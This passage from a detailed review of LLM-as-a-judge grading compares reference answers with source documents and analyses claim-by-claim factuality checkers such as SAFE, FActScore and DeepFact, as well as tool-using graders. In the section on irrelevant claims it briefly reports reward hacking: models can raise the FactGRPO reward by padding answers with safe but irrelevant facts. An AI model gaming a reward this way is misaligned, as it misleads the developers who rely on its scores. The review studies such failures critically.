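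A reference can also disagree with its own source. Fox and colleagues audited 98 clinical notes that clinicians had written as references for public datasets. They found material discrepancies with the transcript in every note, averaging 10.7 per note in one dataset and 7.1 in the other. Over half of the discrepancies in the first dataset were missing facts, some of which a concise note can reasonably leave out, so the count overstates how flawed they are as clinical notes. But a grader using such a note as its standard would still mark down a draft for including a fact that the patient mentioned.

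*A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (2025) says many summarisation studies grade against the source because a text can have multiple valid summaries. Other outputs can still help the grader. *QUEST* (2026), which trains research agents to write reports, has the grader score the reference report and the candidate separately against the same criteria, and uses the reference's score only for calibration. Without the reference, roughly half the reports received scores close to the maximum. The FaithJudge method in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) shows the grader nine other summaries of the same article in which people have marked the unsupported passages. The paper reports substantially better detection of unsupported content than existing methods. The annotations show the grader what tends to go wrong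 in summaries of that article, which a clean reference cannot do, but people have to annotate the summaries first.

### Questions with a single right answer

The result reverses when only one answer is acceptable. HaluEval QA pairs each question with a correct answer, a made-up wrong one and a passage of supporting knowledge. On 500 such pairs, Gemini's balanced accuracy was 0.645 with neither aid, 0.852 with the passage and 0.919 with the reference answer. With both, it was about 0.90, so combining them did no serious harm here.

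Part of the reference's lead comes from simple matching, because each correct answer being graded is identical to the reference and the grader can pass it by noticing this. The grader wrongly rejected only 4.4% of correct answers with the reference, compared with about 15% with the passage. Kumar and colleagues regard the share of wrong answers caught as the fairer comparison, and there the reference leads by only 88.2% to 85.0%. About five points of the reference's lead in balanced accuracy come from passing correct answers, and fewer than two come from catching wrong ones. The lead would probably be smaller in practice, because chatbots usually answer in whole sentences, which match a short reference less closely.

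HaluEval's wrong answers are also much longer than its right ones, averaging 66 characters against 14, according to *Chainpoll* (2023). *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) reports that always choosing the shorter answer picks the right one 95.9% of the time, and excludes the dataset from its own tests for this reason. Gemini with neither aid clearly didn't make full use of this difference, or it would have scored far above 0.645. But the dataset is still a poor basis for estimating how well a grader would do on natural mistakes.

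The length difference may also explain why the uninformed grader's balanced accuracy rose from 0.645 to 0.790 when Kumar and colleagues removed the question, although they had expected it to fall. They suggest that the question prompts the grader to produce its own answer, which it then uses as a reference. That would fit the finance experiments, where graders often did worse with their own answers as keys. But without a question, a bare name can hardly be false, unlike a full sentence, so the grader may have had no grounds to reject it. That would fit the fall in the share of correct answers rejected, from 54% to 20%. The two prompts also differed in wording, so the cause is uncertain.

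Other evidence on single-answer questions is thin. *HistoriQA-ThirdRepublic* (2026) tests graders on questions about French parliamentary debates from 1870 to 1940, giving them either the reference answer or the original documents. With the documents, the grader accepted all 20 answers that people had marked correct, but a grader that accepted every answer would have done the same.

A developer can therefore use a short reference for a factual question or a calculation, where an answer key is enough to judge the reply, and should show the grader the source for a summary. Many questions that users ask assistants fall between these two types. For the question about the average cost of a second floor, the passages give a definite price range, but a good reply could also mention permits, materials or regional differences, and a reference would cover only some of these.

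### The wrong document, and how much of the right one

The benefit of a source might come merely from having something to read. To check this, Kumar and colleagues gave the grader another question's source, matched for task and length. These are the results on RAGTruth, where the grader can make several complaints about one answer:

| Source shown | Marked errors found | Unfounded complaints per error-free answer |
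|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 12.4 |
| Another question's source | 76% | 20.9 |
| The right source | 92% | 7.5 |

With the wrong source, the grader made about two-thirds more unfounded complaints, presumably because the text supported hardly anything in the answer. The share of marked errors it caught also rose by 15 points. Kumar and colleagues attribute this rise to chance, since a document about something else has no information about those errors. Yet in their summary of design rules, they write that wrong material produces more false accusations "without finding more errors", which doesn't match their result. An irrelevant document is also an easier case than a false page on the right subject.

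Adding irrelevant documents alongside the right source did much less damage. The grader found 92.3% of errors with no irrelevant documents, and 90.3%, 88.7% and 87.3% with two, five and ten. Even with ten, it kept about 85% of the benefit of having the source, whereas Kumar and colleagues had predicted it would lose at least half. A system that retrieves many documents can apparently pass them all to the grader, as long as they include the relevant passage.

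It can also pass on much less. Let w be the source, y the text being graded, and a(y, w) the correct verdict on y given w. Kumar and colleagues count a reduced version h(w) of the source as adequate if

h(w) = h(w′) implies a(y, w) = a(y, w′) for every y

Two sources may be reduced to the same extract only if they would lead to the same verdict on every possible text. If the grader already has the text, the extract can contain less, because it only has to settle the claims in that text.

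Kumar and colleagues tested such an extract on 166 RAGTruth answers by selecting the three source sentences closest to each claim, which together made up 11% of the source. The grader found 90.8% of the errors with the extract and 92.7% with the full source, so it kept 98% of its detection rate. This is weak evidence for the extract, because the grader still found 87.0% of the errors when it got only the other 89% of the source, simply by flagging so much. The false alarms are more informative. They rose from 3.36 per error-free answer with the full source to 3.73 with the extract, and nearly tripled with the remainder. This is good evidence that the nearest sentences contain most of what the grader needs, though the extract missed the target the researchers had set in advance, and the false alarm rates come from only 33 error-free answers.

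The extract worked on questions about short retrieved passages but not on long documents, where developers would most like to save text. On HaluEval's summaries, giving the grader the whole document raised balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700, which suggests that the grader could not use a document that long. Giving it only the five sentences closest to each claim slightly lowered accuracy. One difficulty is that a summary sentence may condense several paragraphs, so its support may not fit in any five sentences.

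How the grader sees the source also matters. Numbering the sentences and requiring the grader to cite one for each complaint cut unfounded complaints from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, while the share of errors found fell by only half a point. Telling the grader what counts as an error had a larger effect in a related analysis, removing 3.59 unfounded complaints per error-free answer. Asking the grader to restate the source before grading lowered balanced accuracy on the long summaries from 0.700 to 0.665, even though the restatements were mostly accurate. The fact lists of Fox and colleagues worked better, probably because the grader checked each fact separately, whereas a general restatement gives it nothing specific to check.

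### Which complaints count as finding an error

Several of these figures depend on how complaints are matched to errors. Kumar and colleagues used two methods. The strict one counts an error as found if the complaint quotes some of the marked text. The generous one asks a small language model whether the complaint identifies the error. On a larger RAGTruth sample with 562 marked errors, the source raised the share of errors found from 65% to 91% under the generous method. Under the strict method the source did not help, as the grader found 95% without it and 92% with it.

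The strict method is flawed because an uninformed grader that quotes nearly the whole answer gets credit for nearly every error. The generous method depends on a model's opinion, and no person checked its decisions, but Kumar and colleagues ran two automatic checks. When they paired complaints with errors from other items, the matching model accepted only 3 of 598 pairs. A second model, Claude Haiku 4.5, largely agreed with it on RAGTruth but was about 20 points stricter on the news summaries, both with and without the article. The absolute numbers for the summaries are therefore uncertain, but the comparison between conditions should be more reliable. An earlier run with the strict method gave similar balanced accuracies, 0.59 without the article and 0.79 with it.

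The LLM-AggreFact and HaluEval results avoid the problem because they come from comparing the grader's plain verdict with a label. So do the F1 scores of the three graders, which Kumar and colleagues calculated using RAGTruth's own scoring rules. The findings on wrong documents, irrelevant documents and extracts depend on the generous method.

Kumar and colleagues also wrote down their predictions before most runs, in 83 clauses. They kept these predictions in a private repository without an outside timestamp, so readers cannot confirm when they were written. Of the 81 clauses they tested, the results met the numerical target for 32 and went in the predicted direction for 50. To their credit, they report every failure. Every prediction that used a quantity from information theory to measure single items failed or showed no effect. The predictions that held were mostly broad contrasts, such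 as the one between informed and uninformed graders.

The predictions about the news summaries deserve less weight than their number suggests, because Kumar and colleagues made them after seeing some of the scores. They knew the scores with the article and with nothing when they predicted that the reference would do worse than the article. They had also seen the scores with the reference alone when they predicted that the combination would do badly. They made no prediction for the HaluEval comparison with the reference. Repeated runs gave nearly identical scores, so chance in the grader's sampling probably doesn't explain the results. But the contrast between the two kinds of task comes from one grader and one dataset of each kind, so the exact figures can't be expected to hold for other graders or datasets.

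### Revising an answer on uninformed complaints

A wrong complaint does more damage if a system acts on it. Kumar and colleagues had models revise their own answers on the basis of Gemini's complaints and scored the results without a grader. For IFEval, a set of instructions with checkable requirements such as a word limit, a program checked each requirement. For HaluEval QA and GSM8K, a set of arithmetic problems, they compared the revised answers with the known ones. The figures are the percentage of requirements met or answers correct after one revision:

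| Feedback | IFEval | HaluEval QA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84 | 77 | 88 |
| Told only to revise | 87 | 74 | 69 |
| Uninformed grader's complaints | 70 | 73 | 85 |
| Informed grader's complaints | 88 | 78 | 86 |
| Errors identified by the program or answer key | 90 | 81 | 91 |

On IFEval, the uninformed grader's complaints led the models to fix 90 unmet requirements and break 331 they had met. In 185 of the 331 cases, the grader had wrongly complained about the requirement itself, and the other 146 were side effects of changes elsewhere. Over three rounds on a smaller sample, the share of requirements met fell from 85% to 73%, then 71%, then 68%.

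This grader hadn't seen the instruction, which would be unusual in practice. In a more realistic test, it saw the user's request but not the requirements, as if a developer had put them in a separate system prompt. The share of requirements met still fell by 8 points, compared with a gain of about 6 for models told only to revise. The evidence is weaker on HaluEval, where the grader saw the question and lacked only the supporting passage. The answers got worse, but they got nearly as much worse when the models were told only to revise, so Gemini's complaints may not have added to the harm.

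For arithmetic, the bare instruction to revise was by far the most harmful feedback, making 69 of 265 correct solutions wrong. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model can check its answer against an instruction by rereading the instruction, but that after a calculation it has nothing new to consult and treats the request to revise as a sign that something is wrong.

They then repeated the revisions with complaints from Claude Haiku 4.5. Its complaints again lowered the results on all three datasets when it lacked the source material, but when it had the source, they raised the results by 7 points on IFEval, 16 on HaluEval and 6 on GSM8K. Gemini's complaints, when it had the source, had brought only small gains on IFEval and HaluEval and a slight loss on GSM8K. So among graders with the source, the choice of grader greatly affected how much revision helped.

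## Checking long answers claim by claim with a search engine

When a chatbot writes a biography from memory, the grader has no source document to check it against. A reference answer is little help, because two good biographies of the same person may share few details. The usual solution is to split the answer into single claims, search for evidence on each one, and report how many the evidence supports. The best-known such system is SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024).

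### One biography from start to finish

Take this invented biography: "Ada Holm was a botanist, born in Aarhus in 1871. It is Denmark's second-largest city. She later catalogued the mosses of Iceland." SAFE would process it like this:

1. A language model splits the text into statements with one piece of information each. Here there are five: Holm was a botanist, she was born in Aarhus, she was born in 1871, it is Denmark's second-largest city, and she later catalogued the mosses of Iceland.
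2. The model rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, replacing "she" with "Ada Holm" and "it" with "Aarhus".
3. It drops claims that don't help answer the request. The size of Aarhus tells the reader nothing about Holm, so four claims remain.
4. It writes a search query for each claim, such as "Ada Holm botanist year of birth". By default it searches five times per claim.
5. It reads the results. Suppose a museum's page describes Holm as a botanist from Aarhus born in 1874, and no page mentions Iceland.
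6. It gives each claim a verdict. The profession and birthplace are supported. The birth year and the mosses are not, the first because the page contradicts it and the second because the search found nothing.
7. A program combines the verdicts into a score.

SAFE's score is called F1 at K. In the notation of Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, S is the number of supported claims, T is the number of claims checked, and

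P = S / T

R_K = min(1, S / K)

F1@K = 2 · P · R_K / (P + R_K)

P is precision, and R_K is recall measured against K, the number of supported claims a good answer should contain. If S is 0, the score is 0. For Holm, P = 2/4 = 0.5. With K = 5, recall is 2/5 = 0.4 and F1@5 = 0.4/0.9 ≈ 0.44.

F1@K includes recall because precision alone rewards answers that say very little. The single sentence "Ada Holm was a botanist" has perfect precision but an F1@5 of only 0.33. Amatya and colleagues observed this problem in a model trained on short questions. When asked for biographies, it gave an average of 0.4 supported claims per answer. It had the highest precision of the six models tested but the lowest F1@K.

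The score depends heavily on K. With K = 2, Holm's biography would get 0.67. Amatya and colleagues set K to the median number of claims in answers from a pool of models, and found that changing the pool could change the score of the same answers by more than 0.1. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) calls such a constant semi-arbitrary and reports the number of supported claims instead.

*FACTALIGN* (Huang and Chen, 2024) gives a formula in which recall counts all claims, including unsupported ones. Holm's two unsupported claims would count towards her recall under this formula, making it 4/5 and her score 0.62. Huang and Chen say they follow SAFE's definition, so this may just be a slip in the formula.

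### FActScore and the effect of retrieval

The method goes back to *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), which checked claims against Wikipedia. Its score measures only precision, averaged over the requests a model answers, so a model is not penalized for declining difficult ones.

They had people do the checking first. Freelancers hired through the website Upwork labelled biographies of 183 people by InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI, which had a search engine. Each biography contained 26 to 41 claims on average and cost $4 to check. Min and colleagues then automated the work and tested the same grader, ChatGPT, with and without Wikipedia passages. These are the percentages of claims supported, according to the people and the grader:

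| Author of the biographies | People | Grader without passages | Grader with passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.5 | 82.1 | 47.6 |
| ChatGPT | 58.3 | 90.1 | 65.1 |
| PerplexityAI | 71.5 | 74.8 | 72.3 |

Without passages, the grader overrated InstructGPT by 40 points and ranked PerplexityAI, the most accurate of the three systems, last. With passages, its error was at most seven points for each system, and it ranked them correctly. Badshah and colleagues found a similar benefit for short answers.

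But a grader can match human totals and still misjudge many single claims, because wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancel out. A grader that flipped a coin for every claim would give each system 50%, which is only 7.5 points from the human score for InstructGPT and 8.3 for ChatGPT. The error of less than 2% that Min and colleagues report for their best automatic versions is also measured on totals, and they acknowledge that their estimator makes mistakes on individual claims.

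Relying on Wikipedia also limits what the grader can confirm. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty that mentions that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. FActScore rejects this claim because it isn't on Flaherty's Wikipedia page, although the film's own page confirms it. SAFE avoids this limit by searching Google.

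### The claim of superhuman performance

VentureBeat reported that SAFE agreed with human annotators on 72% of about 16,000 claims. In a sample of 100 disagreements, SAFE was right in 76. The Decoder added that the humans were right in 19, and that SAFE cost $0.19 per answer while the annotators cost $4. Wei and colleagues concluded that "LLM agents can achieve superhuman rating performance", even though SAFE ran on GPT-3.5, already an old model.

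If SAFE and the annotators were right whenever they agreed, these figures would imply that SAFE was right on about 93% of claims and the annotators on about 77%. Both percentages are upper limits, since the two could have agreed on a wrong rating.

Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies' claims, objected that "superhuman" might only mean better than an underpaid crowd worker. The Decoder says the human labels came from an earlier dataset. This was very probably FActScore's, because the cost per answer is the same and the averages that Min and colleagues publish imply about 17,000 claims. If the labels did come from FActScore, the annotators were freelancers who earned $15 to $25 an hour and were not professional fact-checkers.

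What FActScore's annotators were paid may matter less than which sources they could consult. They checked claims against English Wikipedia, while SAFE could search the whole web. A true claim found only on a museum's website would be unsupported for the annotators and supported for SAFE, and both labels would be correct under the instructions given. Some of the 76 human "errors" probably arose this way. Simple carelessness would also have made the annotators disagree with each other, but when two freelancers labelled the same biographies, they agreed on 88% to 96% of claims, far more often than SAFE agreed with the human labels.

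Neither VentureBeat nor The Decoder says who settled the 100 disagreements. If whoever did so had access to the whole web, they would have been applying SAFE's standard of evidence rather than the annotators', which would favour SAFE.

Zhao and colleagues ran a fairer test, in which three annotators with full internet access judged 786 claims from biographies. SAFE agreed with their majority verdict on 84.5% of the claims, and FActScore on 70.0%. SAFE's agreement with annotators was lower in its own evaluation, at 72%. The difference fits the explanation that the earlier annotators used a narrower source, though the samples also differ. Zhao's test can't show superhuman performance, because it counts every disagreement with the human majority as an error.

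Zhao and colleagues also tested their own system, BAFE, which checks Wikipedia first and runs a single Google search only if that fails. It agreed with the annotators on 89.3% of claims. Each answer took 7 minutes and cost about $0.07, compared with nearly 29 minutes and $0.49 for SAFE. Zhao and colleagues suggest that SAFE's extra searches mostly return duplicates and distracting snippets. All three agreement rates depend on the share of claims that were true. Biographies that GPT-4o wrote for the same study had a precision of 90% or more, so on such a sample a grader could match BAFE's 89.3% by accepting every claim.

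Later comparisons with people have a similar weakness. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) reports that GPT-5 nano agreed with one student on 76.5% of 200 claims and with another on 77.0%, while the students agreed with each other on 73.0%. The model could therefore replace either student without lowering agreement, but the students disagreed on more than a quarter of the claims, so agreeing with them is weak evidence that the model was right.

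### Newer systems and graders without search

SAFE's successors are designed to check claims with less searching. VeriScore, from 2024, checks only claims that evidence could confirm or refute, and compares each with a single set of search results. VeriFastScore uses a model trained to extract and check all the claims in an answer together. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) groups related claims so that one search can serve several, and its grader searches only when its confidence is low.

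They used FaStFact-Bench, a set of long answers whose claims people had labelled, to compare these systems with graders that had no search. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims. The last column shows the rate of wrong acceptances.

| Grader | Searches per answer | Macro-F1 | Unsupported claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no search | 0 | 54.3 | 89.7% |
| GPT-4.1, no search | 0 | 70.7 | 61.5% |
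| Claude Opus 4.8, no search | 0 | 72.2 | 42.1% |
| SAFE | 106.9 | 62.1 | 65.6% |
| VeriScore | 19.2 | 60.9 | 50.3% |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 65.0 | 36.3% |
| EAVer, built on Qwen3-8B | 3.1 | 74.1 | 35.9% |

(The search counts are averages over this set and a second one.)

Strong models can do much of this work from memory. Opus 4.8 without search had a higher macro-F1 than SAFE, VeriScore or VeriFastScore. But it accepted 42% of the unsupported claims, and 69% on the second set, which are high rates for a grader meant to catch errors.

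The table compares whole systems rather than one grader with and without search, so we can't conclude from it that searching made SAFE worse. The systems also extract different claims, and the test scores only those that resemble a claim on the annotators' list.

The two Qwen3-8B rows at least share a base model, and wrong acceptances fall from 89.7% to 35.9% between them. However, EAVer was also trained on 1,447 worked examples that Opus 4.8 produced while it could see the correct labels. Some of the improvement may come from learning to doubt plausible claims, which doesn't require a search engine. The older FActScore experiment is therefore still the cleaner test of what retrieved evidence adds for long answers.

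### Reports by research agents

Research agents search the web for many minutes and write long reports with claims that may depend on several scientific papers. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, tested whether graders designed for biographies can check such reports. All of these graders used GPT-4.1:

| Grader | Accuracy | Supported claims passed | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
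| VeriScore | 52.5% | 37.0% | negligible |
| SAFE | 55.9% | 40.6% | negligible |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 98.9% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | 76.3% | 89.0% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 88.2% | $1.16 |

About 60% of the test claims were supported, so a grader that passed everything would have been more accurate than SAFE or VeriScore. Both look for a search snippet that confirms the claim and tend to reject the claim if they don't find one, but the support for claims in research reports is often spread across a paper. GPT-Researcher, a research agent converted into a grader, makes the opposite mistake: it accepts claims based on pages that are merely on the right topic.

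DeepFact-Eval reads the whole report for context, retrieves and summarises documents, and then goes back to each document with specific questions about details the summary may have left out. Its accuracy rose to 87.2% when it used GPT-5 instead of GPT-4.1. Checking a report with 200 claims would cost about $230 at $1.16 per claim, or $42 if the claims were checked in groups of ten.

The labels may favour DeepFact-Eval somewhat. Experts first labelled the claims alone, then revised their labels over three rounds after reading an AI grader's verdicts and arguments. In two rounds, the grader was a version of DeepFact-Eval. The experts could reject its arguments, but they were more likely to discover mistakes it pointed out than mistakes it missed. DeepFact-Eval's results on other datasets are reassuring. For example, it agreed with 84.6% of the uncorrected labels in SciFact, a set of scientific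 claims.

Huang and colleagues revised the labels because the experts' first attempts were poor, even though the experts had doctoral-level training and had published on the topics they worked on. The researchers had hidden claims with known answers among the others, and had made most of these false by inserting an error. The experts judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly, though rejecting all of them would have given more than 80%. After the three rounds of revision, they reached 90.9%.

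Whether a grader outperforms people therefore depends on which human verdict it is compared with. A system could easily beat an expert's first verdict on a claim that takes hours to check, but the same expert is much harder to beat after seeing the system's evidence. For research reports, a grader's disagreements with the human labels may be as useful for finding wrong labels as for finding the grader's mistakes.

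### Splitting claims and losing their context

Splitting an answer into claims can introduce errors before the search begins. If a biography says that Holm denied stealing specimens from a museum, but the model extracts "Holm stole specimens from a museum", the grader will rightly find no support for it and mark down the biography for a claim it doesn't contain. Dropping a qualification such as "probably" or "according to her brother" has a similar effect.

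A claim can also be accurate but too vague to check. For example, a model may extract "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford" from the sentence about Lanny Flaherty's film. The claim doesn't name the film, so a search engine can't identify it. SAFE's rewriting step is meant to prevent this, but a wrong rewrite leads to a search for the wrong film or person.

The list of extracted claims can change from run to run, even when each claim reads well. Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore's extraction twice on the same answers and got identical lists for fewer than half of them. Two of the researchers also examined 300 extracted claims and agreed that 24 were not claims. A small difference between two models' scores may therefore come from how the extractor happened to split their answers.

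*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) avoids most splitting by checking whole sentences. The system draws a graph of each sentence, with the people, places and things as nodes and the stated connections between them as lines. If the graph is connected and no two nodes are more than three steps apart, the grader checks the sentence as a whole. Otherwise it checks each connection separately, with the full sentence still in view, then rewrites any part it cannot settle and searches again. Wang and colleagues report higher average accuracy than existing systems across five base models.

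Grading whole sentences also has a disadvantage, because one sentence can contain both supported and unsupported facts. Min and colleagues found this mix in 40% of ChatGPT's sentences. A grader that gives each sentence a single verdict will fail a sentence with one wrong fact out of five, just as it fails a sentence with five wrong facts. This is acceptable for deciding which sentences need correction, but not for measuring how much of an answer is true.

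### "Not supported" read as "false"

The grader rejected Holm's birth year because a page gave a different year, and it rejected the claim about her work on mosses because its search found nothing. Both rejections lower the biography's score equally. If the catalogue exists but only a library in Reykjavik has a copy, the biography loses points for a true statement. If the grader accepted that claim, precision would be 3/4 and F1@5 would rise from 0.44 to 0.67.

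The audit by Amatya and colleagues suggests that wrong rejections are common. Where the two auditors agreed on a claim, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. The auditors counted a claim as unsupported if the evidence was inconclusive, so the wrong rejections were claims that both auditors thought the evidence supported.

VeriScore gave biographies by Llama 3.1 8B a precision of 35%. If the audit's rates held for these biographies, about 0.35 × 0.97 + 0.65 × 0.35 ≈ 57% of the claims would be supported. This correction is rough because the audit covered a small sample drawn from several models, but it shows that a score from one of these systems can greatly underestimate how much of an answer is true, even if the system ranks models sensibly.

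The choice of source has a similarly large effect. When Amatya and colleagues checked the biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of the web, precision fell by about 20 points and the ranking of the models changed. The Wikipedia passages supported only two-fifths of the claims that web search had supported. Scores from FActScore and SAFE are therefore not comparable, even for the same answers.

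A partial remedy is to separate claims that the evidence contradicts from those it does not settle, as the graders in *DeepFact* and *ElementCheck* do. However, both papers combine the two groups when they calculate accuracy. Separate counts could be more useful to a user, because a contradicted claim needs correcting, while an unsettled one may only need a better source.

Even good evidence leaves some claims open to dispute. *NewsBench* (2026) asked experts about claims in AI-written news reports, such as whether "most states" openly say that the structure of the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit. The experts could reasonably differ on how many states count as "most", and more searching would not resolve such a disagreement about meaning. Their agreement on the test claims was only 0.39 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa.

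### True claims that nobody asked for

SAFE dropped the claim about the size of Aarhus, which gives no information about Holm. A system without this step would count that claim as supported, so Holm's biography would have three supported claims out of five and its F1@5 would rise from 0.44 to 0.60.

VeriScore and BAFE leave out the relevance check. Zhao and colleagues consider it unnecessary because they saw no completely irrelevant statements in model answers. They also cite earlier work in which the check removed relevant facts. Amatya and colleagues found supported but irrelevant claims in 36% to 46% of the biographies from models that answered at length. The findings may differ because Zhao and colleagues studied GPT-4o, while Amatya and colleagues used a small open model. The two teams may also have distinguished digressions from useful background differently.

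When Amatya and colleagues added a relevance check, it lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on general questions. Their audit found that the check correctly judged 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed, so it discards a good deal of relevant material along with the padding.

Padding becomes a bigger problem when developers use the score to train models. Amatya and colleagues retrained models with five published methods for improving factuality. One method, FactGRPO, bases its reward mainly on the number and share of supported claims, and the reward rose with the number of irrelevant claims. A model can raise its reward by adding safe but irrelevant facts, such as details about the subject's home town. When all five methods were applied to the same base model and evaluated on the same tests, none substantially improved on that model.

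FactAlign was another of the five. For it, Huang and Chen built a cheaper version of SAFE in which GPT-3.5 writes up to two queries per claim and reads passages from a 2021 copy of Wikipedia. They report that its counts of supported and unsupported claims correlate with SAFE's at 0.93 and 0.82. These correlations are weaker evidence of agreement than they seem, because long answers tend to have more claims of both kinds under any grader. The counts can therefore correlate even if the two systems often disagree on individual claims.

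They then trained models to prefer answers with an F1@100 above 0.75 and sentences in which every claim was supported. In the original setup, Amatya and colleagues confirmed a gain of 2.7 points for the released model. When they retrained their own version without the general training data that Huang and Chen had mixed in, it lost 2.6 points, whereas the original paper had reported a gain of 24.8. The general data may therefore have contributed more than the claim-level verdicts.

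### What single claims cannot show

A biography can omit something essential without containing a false claim. Min and colleagues give an example about Mary I of England. It says that she became queen in 1553 and that her father's annulment of his marriage had excluded her from the succession, but it doesn't explain how she regained her place. A grader can confirm every sentence without detecting this omission.

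The recall term in F1 at K doesn't solve this, because it counts every supported claim equally, however important it is. Five facts about Mary's clothes would raise it as much as five about her reign. To detect an omission, a grader needs a list of what the answer should contain. In *An Open and Reproducible Deep Research Agent for Long-Form Question Answering*, Yamada, Ikeda and colleagues (2025) make this list by extracting key points from the web pages that people clicked on after searching for the same question. A grader then compares the answer with ten of these points. They call the result factuality, although an answer could cover all ten points and still make false claims elsewhere.

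True claims can also mislead when combined. Suppose Holm's biography said: "In 1902, the museum discovered that rare specimens were missing. Holm left the museum the same year." If both sentences are true, a claim-level grader gives them full marks. Most readers will conclude that she stole the specimens, even if she left to get married and the museum later found them. Min and colleagues warn that FActScore may not suit text with intentional or implicit deception. Checking whole sentences wouldn't help, since the false suggestion comes from placing two true sentences together. A grader would also have to state what the passage implies and search for evidence on that.

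## Graders that decide for themselves when to search or run code

SAFE looks up every claim it extracts, even those its model could have confirmed from memory, and it has no other way to check them. A grader that chooses when to use tools might run a program to see whether it works, search for the dates in a biography, and judge a poem just by reading it. This can save money and widens the range of answers it can check. But the grader also has to recognize when it needs a tool, because it won't look up a fact if it is confident in a wrong answer.

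### Choosing tools by the type of answer

Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, added such a choice to ordinary pairwise graders. Their system has three steps:

1. A language model reads each answer and responds to a short list of questions, such as whether the text might benefit from running code. Its responses determine which tools run.
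2. Each chosen tool examines each answer. The fact checker follows SAFE's claim-by-claim procedure without the relevance check. The code tool passes the answer to OpenAI's code interpreter, which can write its own tests, run them and draw a conclusion. The maths tool is the same interpreter with instructions for checking calculations.
3. The model reads the question, both answers and the tools' reports, and picks the better answer.

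If no tool seems useful, the ordinary grader decides alone. If tools seem useful for only one of the two answers, the system flips a coin to decide whether to use them.

These are the percentages of pairs in which the grader picked the right answer, where 50 is chance:

| Answers | Model and prompt | No tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual texts | GPT-4o, simple | 63 | 81 |
| Long factual texts | GPT-4o, detailed | 78 | 80 |
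| Competition programs | GPT-3.5 Turbo, simple | 31 | 71 |
| Competition programs | GPT-4o, detailed | 38 | 72 |
| Mathematics (RewardMATH) | GPT-4o, simple | 75 | 93 |
| Mathematics (RewardMATH) | GPT-4o, detailed | 88 | 93 |

The simple prompt only asks which text is better. The detailed one, from the benchmark Arena-Hard, has longer instructions and tells the grader to write its own answer first.

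GPT-4o mini wrote the factual texts, 100 pairs in all, and the researchers planted one to three wrong names, numbers or dates in one text of each pair. In a pair about the Leaning Tower of Pisa, one text gives the tower nine storeys and the other gives it eight. Tools raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 18 points with the simple prompt, but switching to the detailed prompt without any tools raised it by 15. A prompt can't supply facts, so GPT-4o must already have known much of what it needed, and the simple prompt had failed to make it check. With the better prompt in place, searching added two points. (The two figures with tools come from the same runs and differ only where the system fell back on the ordinary grader, so they are really one result compared with two baselines.)

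The largest gains were on competition programs, but part of them has little to do with running code. The correct programs came with the dataset, and the wrong ones were failed attempts by GPT-4. Without tools, every grader preferred the wrong program more than half the time, possibly because models favour text that resembles their own. The detailed-prompt grader rose from 38% to 72% with the tool, but random guessing would have scored 50%, so only the last 22 points show that the tool helped it tell working programs from broken ones.

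### Where tools brought nothing or did harm

Findeis and colleagues found that every tool-using grader they tested did worse than GPT-4o with the detailed prompt and no tools on 116 school maths problems from GSM8K, all of which GPT-4o had failed to solve. The graders had to choose between the official solution and GPT-4o's wrong one, and those with tools chose the official solution about 56% of the time. A likely reason is that a model that misreads a problem will also write a program for the misread problem, and the program's output will then match the wrong answer. On RewardMATH, whose problems weren't chosen because GPT-4o had failed them, using tools scored five points higher than even the detailed prompt, although the results with tools come from a single run.

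Tools reduced accuracy most on simple programming tasks, where graders based on GPT-4-class models already picked the right program more than 97% of the time without them. Adding tools lowered accuracy by up to nine points, and Findeis and colleagues suggest that the code interpreter added noise. On general chat and safety questions, the loss was at most about two points. The researchers inspected 30 errors on these questions and found that the system had chosen the wrong tool in nine. For example, it fact-checked two replies to a dangerous request and preferred the more accurate one when it should have chosen the refusal.

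The three-step procedure was necessary. When Findeis and colleagues gave GPT-4o web search and a code interpreter and let it decide how to use them, it did no better on any of four test sets than it did without the tools. With the detailed prompt, it often failed to give its verdict in the required format. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones may need less guidance.

### Training a grader to run Python

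In *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) made tool use part of the training of their grader, TIR-Judge. The grader writes some reasoning and a Python program, reads the program's output and continues reasoning. It can repeat this cycle before giving its verdict.

One task is to write a letter to a friend in all capitals, using the letter O at least 40 times. TIR-Judge wrote a few lines of Python, which showed that the first candidate answer had 58 O's and was all in capitals, while the second had 60 but contained lower-case letters, so it picked the first. Qwen3-8B, the model TIR-Judge was built from, tried to count by reading and got 23 and 20. It then wrote that 20 was more than 23 and picked the second.

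In reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at a task, and training makes the attempts that earned more reward more likely. TIR-Judge's reward for an attempt is

R = R_c × (0.1 + 0.9 × [R_t = 1 and R_f = 1])

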